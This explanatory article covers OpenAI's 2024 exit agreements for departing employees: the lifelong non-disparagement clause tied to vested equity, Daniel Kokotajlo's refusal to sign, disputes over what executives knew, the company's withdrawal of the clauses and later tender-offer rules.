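# OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements: the non-disparagement clauses, their withdrawal and the dispute that followed

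## The exit agreement and how it became public

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). About a month earlier, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned and refused to sign. Within a week of the article, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and it released most former staff from the promise.

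### What the employees stood to lose

Technology firms pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company, and at OpenAI it often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Employees earn their grant of equity gradually by staying at the company, and the part they have already earned is called vested equity. Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company for OpenAI's equity, set the default timetable in its company agreement. A quarter of the grant vested after one year, and the rest vested in equal monthly portions over the next three years. A person who resigned after exactly two years would have vested half the grant and would forfeit the other half.

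Employees who leave ordinarily forfeit their unvested equity, but people who work at start-ups regard vested equity as pay they have already received. In her second report for Vox, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees*, published on 22 May 2024, Piper wrote that staff no more expect a company to take back vested equity (a clawback) than to reclaim salary it has paid.

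OpenAI's equity in 2024 consisted of units in a holding company, Aestas, LLC, which gave holders a claim on OpenAI's profits. Aestas warned holders on the first page of its agreement that it "may never make a profit" and could reinvest any cash it had without paying them. For most employees, then, the units were worth what a buyer would pay.

Finding a buyer was difficult because OpenAI was a private company. Its equity did not trade on an exchange, and holders could not transfer units without the company's consent. They usually sold through a tender offer, in which the company lets holders sell some of their equity to chosen buyers. Fortune (2024) described one from December 2024, in which the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock. Only people whose grants were more than two years old could sell, each could sell at most $10 million, and current employees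 would get priority if too many people wanted to take part. OpenAI had held only three tender offers between its founding in 2015 and June 2024, according to CNBC, in *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024).

Between tender offers, a former employee can hold valuable equity but be unable to sell it. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded a company and was trying not to think about vested equity that was still locked up.

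### The text of the agreement

The exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned had two parts, a separation letter and a contract headed "General Release". Most of the letter covers laptops, key cards and health insurance. But under one sentence in the middle, anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims "within 60 days in order to retain such Units".

In a release of claims, an employee normally gives up the right to sue over things that happened during the job. The agreement of Aestas, LLC required a "general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company, and that passage did not mention criticism. The contract that departing employees received included a very broad waiver of claims, but it also included several promises unrelated to lawsuits. An employee who had read the Aestas terms carefully would have had little reason to expect those promises.

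Clause 1 sets out what the leaver gets in return for signing. A contract needs each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration, and employers usually pay severance for a departing worker's signature. OpenAI offered only to let employees keep equity they already had: the employee "will retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". Under clause 2, the leaver also accepts that she has no right to any other equity, and that even those units depend on the agreement staying in effect.

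In clause 10, the departing employee promises to keep the "terms and monetary settlement amount" confidential "now and forever". The employee may tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but is in breach if any of them passes the information on. There are exceptions for legally required disclosures, protected labour rights and information about sexual harassment or abuse.

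Many people repeated Piper's summary of the secrecy rule: "Even acknowledging that the NDA [non-disclosure agreement] exists is a violation of it." This goes somewhat further than clause 10, which covers the terms and the amount but does not mention the contract's existence. A leaver who said only that she had signed some papers on her way out would probably have been safe. But to explain her silence, she would have to reveal that she had promised not to criticise the company, and that promise is one of the terms. Clause 12, on confidential information, makes her position worse because its definition includes OpenAI's "practices" and "contract provisions". Piper's summary is therefore about right as a description of the agreement's practical effect.

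Clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, bars the departing employee from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party about OpenAI or people connected with it, including its officers, directors, employees, lawyers and equity holders. The clause has no end date and no exception for true statements, so it covers derogatory statements even when they are accurate.

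Two phrases soften this. The statement must come "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", which perhaps leaves room for grumbling to a friend or for a dry technical objection. How much room is a question for a private arbitrator in San Francisco, with the loser paying the winner's legal fees, and few people would want to find out that way. The clause also leaves untouched any rights that a worker cannot sign away, including "protected concerted activity" under the National Labor Relations Act, the US statute that protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. Former colleagues comparing their severance terms might shelter under that. An article arguing that OpenAI is careless about catastrophic risk would have a much harder time. (Clause 5 separately preserves the right to give information to government agencies.)

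Under clause 11, OpenAI could claim damages from a leaver who broke the secrecy or non-disparagement terms, and ask for an order to stop her. If it established the breach, it could also recover its legal costs and any payment made under the agreement, "including without limitation any equity interests". The leaver had received only her own vested units under the agreement, so she would have to hand those back. Clause 11 also refers to non-competition obligations "set forth in this Agreement", although none of the numbered clauses contains one and two of them are blank. The reference looks like a leftover from a longer template.

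### Three powers over the units

The Aestas company agreement gave the exit agreement its force by letting OpenAI cancel a former employee's units, exclude her from tender offers, or buy her out against her will.

The most direct of these is cancellation. If a leaver does not deliver a release within 60 days, her units fall to zero as of the day she left, and she must repay any distribution she would not have received without them. Aestas, LLC also reserved the right, at its "sole and absolute discretion", to cancel the units of a member it removes on certain grounds, including a good-faith finding that keeping her would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests. Vox described this second provision as covering anyone the company terminates, but the wording is narrower. Once a member resigns, the agreement treats her as an "assignee" with economic rights and no longer as a full member,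 so it is unclear whether the company could still cancel her units under this provision.

OpenAI can exclude a former employee from tender offers without cancelling her units. The holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, decides when a tender takes place, at what price, how many units people may sell and who may take part. A former employee who is left out keeps her units but cannot turn them into money, possibly for many years.

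Forced redemption worried some former staff most. The company may "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" buy out a former employee for cash equal to the "Fair Market Value" of their interest, so the payout depends on who determines that value. Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to send the tax authorities a form stating that the fair market value of the grant was $0, and CNBC saw a copy of one. This raised the question of whether OpenAI could buy back millions of dollars of units for nothing.

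US tax practice commonly values a claim on future profits at zero on the day of the grant, because the holder would receive nothing if the company closed that day. That valuation probably would not justify a repurchase at $0. The redemption clause refers to the value of the interest, which most naturally means its value when the company buys it, years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. One former employee wrote to the company in late May to ask when it would force people to sell at fair market value, and he had received no answer by the time CNBC published.

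To see how these terms work together, suppose an engineer resigns with vested units worth $3 million at the last tender price, the price doesn't change, and OpenAI uses the powers it has in writing.

If she signs, she keeps the $3 million in units but may not criticise OpenAI, even after she has sold them. CNBC reported that in at least two of OpenAI's early tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million each. Under that limit, she would sell $2 million in the first round open to her and the remaining $1 million in the next, perhaps a year later.

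If she refuses to sign, her units go to zero when the 60 days end, and she loses $3 million. She can then criticise the company but still can't reveal anything confidential, because the confidentiality obligation she accepted when she joined continues whether or not she signs. If OpenAI instead excludes her from tenders, she keeps units worth $3 million on paper but has nobody to sell them to.

If she signed, sold $2 million of units and then published a critical essay, OpenAI would first have to prove the breach. If it succeeded, it could take her remaining $1 million in units, argue that it could also recover the $2 million from the sale, and claim damages and legal fees. At worst, she would end up with less than if she had refused to sign. OpenAI says it has never cancelled anyone's vested units, but people deciding whether to sign could not have known that it would not cancel theirs.

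### Seven days to sign

They also had little time to decide. The separation letter gave employees 60 days to deliver a release, but under clause 24 the general release was void unless they signed it within seven days. Anyone who missed that deadline still had more than seven weeks to deliver a release, but in practice needed OpenAI to send a fresh copy or accept other wording.

Vox reviewed two cases in which the documents expired after a week. When one departing employee asked for a second week to review them, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added that the company was following proper procedure. A week is little time to find an employment lawyer who also understands profit-sharing units in a Delaware company, yet in clause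 9 the employee declared that she was signing without duress and that she either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one.

Most people signed. After one former employee declined the first version and sought legal counsel, OpenAI's later papers warned instead that anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Piper pointed out that this made the equity just as conditional on a signature, while OpenAI could still say truthfully that it had clawed back nothing. CNBC found that the departure paperwork also required anyone taking part in a tender to be in compliance with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI".

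Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball", but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their equity. The two lawyers were not really disagreeing, because Benton-Hayes was talking about cancelling equity and Brayley about controlling its sale. If both are right, the threat to restrict sales, which OpenAI turned to after the former employee found a lawyer, had more precedent than the threat to cancel equity.

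### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He came to think that the company's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. In 2023 he told the chief executive, Sam Altman, that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He later said that Altman seemed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues in a farewell email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. Kevin Roose quoted the email in a New York Times article, which the NZ Herald republished that June.

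Kokotajlo explained on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, why he had refused to sign. A user called simeon_c had suggested that donors might make up part of his loss. "I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," Kokotajlo wrote. He added that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, that media attention scared him a bit, and that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. He also said that the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, and that he had only avoided taking on new obligations when he left.

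He estimated that the equity "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When another user asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 of every $100 it would have had. He told Roose that the vested units were worth roughly $1.7 million. By those figures, the rest of the family's net worth was about $300,000. TIME put the equity at approximately $2 million, which could be a rougher valuation of the same holding.

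At least one commenter in the thread that simeon_c started thought Kokotajlo must be describing unvested equity, since companies do not normally require departing employees to sign an agreement to keep vested equity. The commenter later edited the comment to concede that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal" and that the clawback had depended on whether the employee signed.

Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity, although he wrote that he "gave up" equity and Piper reported that he had had to surrender it. In its 22 May statement to Vox, OpenAI said that it had never taken away vested equity, "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", and he had not signed. Later accounts are worded more carefully. 80,000 Hours, introducing him on its podcast, described his refusal as "risking giving up millions of dollars". When he made that decision, the only information he had was a letter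 saying he would lose the units.

He was one of several people who left OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, including two whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks. The last two on his list, in mid-May, were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control future AI systems smarter than humans. By August, according to Kokotajlo's count in Fortune (2024), about 16 remained of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.

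### The article of 17 May

Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Sutskever's was warm and conventional. Outsiders spent several days guessing at what had happened, and hardly anyone who had worked at OpenAI would comment. On Friday 17 May, Piper offered a reason for the silence. She wrote that she had seen the exit agreement, and that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or risk losing their vested equity. Her report gave outsiders a good reason to stop taking the silence of other former employees as contentment. The agreement cannot account for every case, since Leike had published a sharp criticism of OpenAI's priorities that same morning.

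OpenAI did not comment before the article appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson sent Piper a statement that said, "We have never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity." It added that the company would not do so if people declined to sign a release or a non-disparagement agreement. Piper's sources close to OpenAI understood this second part as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." OpenAI's statement did not mention tender offers or the people who had already signed.

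## What OpenAI's leaders said they knew, and what the documents show

Sam Altman responded to the article the next day, Saturday 18 May 2024, in a post on X. He wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. He conceded that the exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and said it should never have been in any document or communication. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He added that the team had been fixing the standard paperwork for "the past month or so", as Zee News reported in *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity*.

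Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave employees much the same account in an internal message that Vox obtained. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. He wrote that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and took the blame for how long that had taken.

### What can be said for this account

Executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, and they rely on the lawyers to point out what matters. Because contract law usually binds signers even to terms they haven't read, a signature is better evidence that an executive was responsible for the terms than that he knew about them.

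Kwon's date of 2019 makes Altman's account more plausible. The Aestas agreement was an "amended and restated" contract, meaning a new version of an older one. Someone signing a new version will mostly look at what has changed, and a clause left over from 2019 would not be among the changes.

Staff also seem to have been copying at least part of the general release that OpenAI used in 2024 from an old form. Aestas had once been a limited partnership, and under the release, unvested equity still expired according to "applicable limited partnership agreements". The accompanying letter cites limited liability company agreements instead.

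In their favour, both men also apologised quickly and took personal responsibility, and no case of cancelled vested equity has come to light since.

### Whose names are on the papers

Piper had hundreds of pages of leaked documents for her second report, on 22 May, and she published the most important ones. Four senior people at OpenAI had signed them.

| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | Loss of vested units | Ban on criticism |
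|---|---|---|---|
| Holding-company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Yes | Not in the passage on releases |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, general counsel | Yes | No |
| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Yes | Yes |

Piper said she had read the holding-company agreement, which OpenAI had cited as its authority for the exit terms, and then checked who had set up the arrangement. All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's.

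Piper asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses had got into the holding-company documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon sent a statement saying that OpenAI was "sorry for the distress this has caused" and had been working to fix the problem as quickly as possible. Piper also asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the clauses in a document he had signed, and OpenAI did not respond to that question. She could not establish who had authorised the later warning to one former employee that he would be ineligible for tender offers.

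Some of the coverage went further than Piper did. She wrote that the signatures "complicate" the executives' claim, and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed such papers without realising what was going on. Business Insider reported that her story "questions" Altman's claim. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know".

### Why a clean record on clawbacks proves little

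Altman's statement that OpenAI never clawed back vested equity may well be true, but outsiders can't tell from that whether the company meant its threat to cancel equity. If the threat got nearly everyone to sign, OpenAI would have had little reason to carry it out.

Only the cases of people who refused to sign can help tell these apart, and Kokotajlo's does not. Even if he had left on 1 April, his 60 days would have run until 31 May, nine days after OpenAI promised never to take vested equity from anyone, so nobody can say what would have happened to his units if Piper had not published. People who left before about 18 March without signing would be more useful cases, because their deadline passed before her first article. OpenAI implied in its 22 May statement that there were some, but gave no number.

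If such people exist, they kept their units after missing the deadline either because someone waived the cancellation rule or because nobody applied it. A waiver would call Kwon's account into question, since it would mean that someone at OpenAI knew about the provision before the "catch" of April 2024. Neglect would fit his account better, but it would also mean that these former employees kept their equity by luck.

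### Who knew what

It is harder to judge whether Altman knew, partly because the word "this" in his post is vague. He could have meant that he did not know the documents allowed OpenAI to cancel vested equity, or that he did not know his staff were using that power to pressure people who were leaving. His April 2023 signature is evidence that he knew about the power, because it is in the agreement he signed, but it is almost no evidence of whether he knew about the pressure.

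It is also weak evidence that he knew about the ban on criticism. Altman could have read the Aestas passage on releases closely without learning that departing employees were promising never to criticize the company. Futurism later wrote that the leaked documents showed Altman had signed off on the non-disparagement clause itself, but it was Lightcap who signed the release containing that clause.

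On the public evidence, Altman signed documents that included the power to cancel vested equity, and 13 months later he said he had not known about it. Nobody has produced proof that he had noticed the provision when he signed. He conceded roughly this much when he wrote that he "should have" known.

Kwon is in a more difficult position because he signed as general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer, and the letter was short. Most of it covers routine matters, and the sentence on vested units is easy to find and understand. But the letter went out under Yoon's name, and Kwon signed underneath to acknowledge it on behalf of a related entity, OpenAI GP, LLC. An executive may sign many such acknowledgments without reading the letters.

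However, the letter had changed since 2019. It cites agreements dated 2023 and declares the leaver a "Withdrawn Member" as those agreements define the term, so someone had revised it fairly recently. The text they worked from probably included the 60-day sentence.

Kwon's message could still be honest if by "catch" he meant noticing that the provision was wrong, rather than discovering that it existed. Some staff knew that signing was tied to equity, because they were warning departing employees about it by email. Lawyers and administrators can apply a bad rule for years without asking whether it is bad. But on that reading, his message does not support the idea that the leadership had been unaware of the terms.

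Lightcap signed the only document that set out the whole bargain, in which the departing employee kept her units and promised her silence. Clause 12 of the release also required departing employees to get written consent from the chief operating officer, Lightcap, before disclosing confidential information. Piper's article contains no explanation from him or from Yoon, who had recently left the company.

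### Whether a fix was already under way

Altman and Kwon both said the repairs began about a month before the article, which would be around mid-April. Piper's dates don't establish whether OpenAI's representatives sent the emails pressing leavers to sign before or after that. She dated the email insisting on the seven-day deadline only to "this spring" and gave no date for the one that warned about equity.

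If either email went out in late April or May, OpenAI was still pushing people to accept terms that its team had already decided to change. If both went out in March, they are consistent with what Altman and Kwon said. The date of Kokotajlo's departure doesn't settle the timing, because it is too close to when the team is said to have caught the problem.

OpenAI also missed an obvious chance to mention the repairs. On 17 May, Piper asked whether the promise not to cancel equity was a change of policy. It would have helped the company to reply that it had been rewriting the papers since April, but the spokesperson said only that the statement reflected reality. Perhaps nobody had told the press office about the rewriting. OpenAI first claimed publicly that a fix was under way after the article had already damaged the company.

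Altman did not explain what the team was fixing, either. He may have meant the later version of the papers, which warned about tender offers instead of cancellation. If so, his statement was accurate but would have done little to reassure former employees. One former employee's challenge to the legality of the first version, or Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, may even have led the team to "catch" the provision. That is a guess from the rough timing. If it is right, the apology would look worse, because the company would have started fixing the papers only when people stopped signing.

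### Markov's accusation

The most direct accusation of lying came eleven months later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, alleged that they had betrayed its nonprofit mission. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, asked the federal court in California for permission to file a brief in the case. The filing included a three-page sworn declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher.

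Sharon Goldman's 2025 Fortune article, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quoted Markov's conclusion that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". Markov said Altman had lied about his knowledge of, and involvement in, the practice of making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. Markov inferred that Altman was probably lying to staff about other important matters too, including how sincerely OpenAI held to its charter, in which it promised to develop AGI for the benefit of everyone.

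Futurism reported the basis for the charge. Markov learned of the clause in 2024, Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting that he had not known of it, and Vox then published the documents with his signature. The Decoder also reported Altman's denial, followed by the signed documents.

Markov's argument, as these outlets describe it, rests heavily on the signature that Piper had already found. Markov adds sworn testimony that Altman also made the denial to the employees it concerned. That makes it harder to excuse Altman's post of 18 May as a hurried weekend message that was more sweeping than he intended, but it does not establish what he had read in April 2023. If what Altman denied at the meeting was knowledge of the ban on criticism, as Futurism's account implies, the agreement he signed does not directly contradict him.

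Markov had interests on both sides. He was working at Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. But he told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

OpenAI did not comment directly on the brief's allegations about Altman. In a statement, it defended its restructuring plans and noted that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers later refused permission for the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. The brief therefore led to no finding on whether Altman had lied.

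### Later reporting on Altman's candour

In June 2025, two nonprofit watchdogs published *The OpenAI Files*, a report on the company's governance, leadership and safety culture. According to Beatrice Nolan (2025), they compiled it from legal documents, media coverage and insider accounts. Such a compilation can make a pattern easier to see, but it is less help in establishing whether one man knew about one clause, because that depends on whether any of its sources was in a position to know.

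Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker in April 2026. One story in it, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, closely resembles the dispute over the exit papers. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was still at OpenAI when he discovered that a deal with Microsoft contained a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from mergers. When he raised it with Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman told the magazine that he did not remember this.

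The story may show that Altman lies about contracts, or that he closes deals without knowing what is in them. If he does the latter, he could easily have signed the Aestas agreement without knowing its terms. If Amodei's account is right, he had to bring in a colleague even after reading the text aloud, which makes lying somewhat more likely. Either way, the story concerns a different contract, several years earlier.

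### Records that could settle the matter

Ordinary office records would decide these questions. Drafts of the Aestas agreement, along with any summary the lawyers gave Altman before he signed, could show whether anyone had pointed out the cancellation clause to him. Messages between Altman, Kwon and Yoon from the spring of 2024 could show when the "catch" happened and whether anyone had told Altman that Kokotajlo was refusing to sign.

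A dated draft of the new exit papers would test the claim that repairs had begun in April, and its wording would show whether the team meant to stop pressuring departing employees or only to change how it did so. OpenAI kept employees' equity accounts on a platform called Shareworks. To check for clawbacks, an auditor could compare those accounts with the list of people who left without signing and see whether anyone's vested units had ever gone to zero.

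## How far the reversal freed former employees

OpenAI made its promises over two days. On Wednesday 22 May 2024, Altman and other executives answered questions about the exit contract at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, the company told Vox in a statement that it would never take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed. It also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

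On Thursday OpenAI told former employees that, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to the message quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC, which also saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would stop enforcing non-solicitation terms as well, which keep former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. This went further than Altman's first apology, because the company now committed to finding and releasing the people who had signed.

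### The mutual exception

In a mutual non-disparagement clause, each side promises not to disparage the other. OpenAI's standard release bound only the employee, but a senior employee with a good lawyer can sometimes get the same promise from the company. OpenAI did not explain why it kept the mutual clauses. One likely reason is that if it released only the former employee, they could disparage the company while it still could not disparage them. Cancelling both promises would require the former employee's agreement, and they might prefer to keep the protection.

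The exception for mutual clauses probably explains why Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. Piper later wrote that Sutskever had a mutual clause and that Anthropic's leaders probably did too. The people still bound may have been few, but they knew a great deal about the company.

Outsiders had trouble checking who was free to speak, because the agreement's terms were secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted on LessWrong on 30 May 2024, listed more than 500 former staff who might have signed the agreement, five of whom had publicly reported being released from it. The title refers to "warrant canaries", statements on some companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for data. A company that receives one can delete the statement without breaking the secrecy order. The post invited former employees who were free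 to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more informative. An early version counted at least 12 people on the list who now worked on AI policy and 6 who worked on safety evaluations.

The figure of 500 is an upper estimate. Several people on the list replied that they had never signed, and one had left before any equity vested. The figure of five is also an unreliable measure of how many people OpenAI had released. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and that all of them later told her they were free. She saw nothing they had in common that OpenAI could have used to single them out. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual clauses. OpenAI had not reliably contacted people who signed before 2019, but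 it released those who asked.

One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, gave a reason why former employees released from the terms might say nothing. The commenter's email lifted the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms but did not mention the secrecy clause, so announcing the release would have meant revealing the agreement. The commenter asked for and received permission from human resources to talk about it. Others had received an email with broader wording, in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement."

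### What the release left in place

OpenAI treated the matter as settled. It had withdrawn the clauses and cancelled nobody's units, and it told Vox that former employees had always been "eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they work". That statement did not address how much each person could sell, or whether OpenAI could exclude someone who had criticised it. Piper wanted OpenAI to commit to excluding nobody from a sale for refusing to sign or for speaking out.

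Former employees were also still bound by confidentiality obligations. Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and become head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, thought these did more to prevent criticism than the non-disparagement clause. She wrote in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that anything she had observed inside the company was confidential, so the clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. Once released from the clause, for example, a former safety researcher could cite OpenAI's public record to argue that it launches products too fast, but she still could not describe the internal test results that had convinced her of it.

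Former employees also faced tighter limits on selling their equity. CNBC reported in June 2024 that when early tender offers limited former employees to $2 million each, current employees could sell up to $10 million. At those limits, a former employee with $10 million in vested units would have needed five rounds to sell what a current employee could sell in one, and OpenAI had never held that many rounds.

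Former employees who had joined competitors went through a separate tender process. This is reasonable in that sellers in a tender expect financial information about the company, which it would not want a rival's staff to read. But a separate process also lets a company offer worse terms to people who join competitors, and Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, wrote that the earlier offers had penalised them.

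### The June change and the sales that followed

CNBC also reported that OpenAI changed the rules later that month. Former employees, including those who worked for competitors, would have the same sales limit as current staff, and OpenAI would no longer enforce its right to buy people out against their will. If holders wanted to sell more than the buyers would take, current employees would still have priority.

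| Power over a leaver's units | What OpenAI gave up | When | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling them | Any cancellation of vested units, signed release or not | 22–23 May 2024 | No stated exception |
| Excluding the holder from tender offers | Lower limits for former staff and the separate track for competitors' staff | June 2024 | Control over whether and when to hold a tender; priority for current staff |
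| Forced redemption at "Fair Market Value" | Enforcement of the clause | June 2024 | The clause itself, unless OpenAI has since amended the agreement |

In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would also remove other provisions that could be used to punish people for raising concerns, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kwon's reply of 31 July did not describe the June change. On equity, OpenAI only repeated that it would not cancel vested units and said that it had updated its documents accordingly. NDTV reported that OpenAI also pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones.

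The SoftBank tender of December 2024 followed the June rules, which were less equal in practice than they sounded. About 400 current and former employees could sell at $210 a share. According to Goldman's source, the eligible stock was worth $2 billion, $400 million more than SoftBank would buy. Eligible current employees were guaranteed sales up to the $10 million limit, while former employees were guaranteed only $2 million each, which had previously been their maximum. If everyone had tried to sell as much as possible, the whole shortfall would have fallen on former employees.

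This was still an improvement. Goldman pointed out that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, seemed to meet the conditions for selling any shares they held. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its staff were taking part.

In October 2025 OpenAI raised the limit to $30 million. More than 600 current and former employees sold a total of $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 sold the full amount, according to Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Those totals do not separate former employees from current ones, so they do not show whether the two groups fared equally. OpenAI later let current and former employees donate eligible shares to charity, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*. Barnes had not been allowed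 to donate hers.

Some former employees still cannot sell their shares. Andrew Ho, who left in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell about $700,000 in shares until OpenAI had gone public and a further lock-up period had passed. He would also have failed the two-year holding rule of the 2024 tender, so his case is not evidence of retaliation. It may even be mild evidence against it, because the morning after he announced his departure, he wrote publicly that the leading AI companies were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell.

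A harder test would be whether someone who attacked OpenAI's conduct could then sell their shares. Markov is one candidate because he had much of his savings in OpenAI equity and supported a brief that accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). If he and any of the other eleven with shares were able to sell in October 2025 on the same terms as everyone else, former employees would have good reason to trust the new rules.

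### Whether the promise was ever binding

Some former employees doubted that they had needed to be released. Barnes wrote that, based on recent legal advice, she understood the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. The main argument is that a leaver's promise does not bind her unless she receives consideration, meaning something new in return, and OpenAI gave her only the vested units it already owed her.

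OpenAI could reply that it did not owe her the units unconditionally. The Aestas agreement had always required a release within 60 days, so by letting her keep the units, the company gave her something she would otherwise have lost. This argument is fairly strong for the waiver of legal claims but much weaker for the lifelong ban on criticism, which the Aestas passage on releases did not mention. OpenAI would have to argue that a release "acceptable to the company" could contain any terms it liked, and an arbitrator might well resist that.

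OpenAI could have fixed the weakness by giving the departing employee something extra, such as severance pay or its own promise not to disparage them. The mutual clauses it kept in May 2024 included that promise, so they were probably the ones it had the best chance of enforcing.

Clause 20 of OpenAI's release put disputes under California law, which gave departing employees some protection. Since 2022, the state has required any separation agreement that restricts what a worker may disclose about workplace conditions to include a statement that the worker may still disclose unlawful acts. Clause 14 itself has only a general exception for rights that nobody can sign away, so a former employee could argue that it didn't meet this requirement. The same law gives workers at least five business days to consider the agreement, a minimum that OpenAI's seven days would normally just meet.

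The National Labor Relations Board ruled in February 2023, in a case about McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, that an employer can break the law merely by offering a severance agreement with broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. The ruling protects ordinary employees but not supervisors. Under a separate federal statute, workers aged 40 or over can waive age-discrimination claims only in return for something beyond what they are already owed, and only if they are given at least 21 days to consider the offer. OpenAI's release included age claims among those that departing employees gave up.

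None of these laws gives a former employee a general right to argue in public that her old company is being reckless. Reckless work on AI may be legal, and it may have little to do with anyone's pay or hours. If an arbitrator struck out one term of the agreement, clause 18 would keep the rest in force, including the confidentiality terms.

Benton-Hayes and Brayley, the lawyers reporters quoted at the time, addressed the equity more than the non-disparagement clause. Brayley's point that private companies have discretion over the resale of their shares is the best argument on OpenAI's side, but it supports the company's control of tender offers and does little to show that the non-disparagement clause is valid.

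Barnes also questioned whether the release itself was valid. Clause 19 allowed changes to the agreement only in a document signed by both parties, and OpenAI had sent her an informal email. She probably had little to fear, because California's Civil Code lets a party who is owed an obligation give it up in writing without receiving anything in return. An email with the words "is releasing" fits that rule better than one with "does not intend to enforce," because a company can change its intentions. But even with the weaker wording, OpenAI would have struggled to enforce the non-disparagement clause after making the same promise to the press and to five senators.

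### How a doubtful clause keeps people quiet

A former employee has to decide whether to speak before anyone has ruled on the clause. If a lawyer told the engineer with $3 million in units that her chance of losing them was only one in twenty, her expected loss would be $150,000 before legal fees, for an essay that earns her nothing. OpenAI would have had reasons not to sue. Barnes thought it would be totally against the company's interests to take someone to court over reasonable criticism about safety. But a former employee who has never seen how the company responds to such criticism has to guess whether it would sue.

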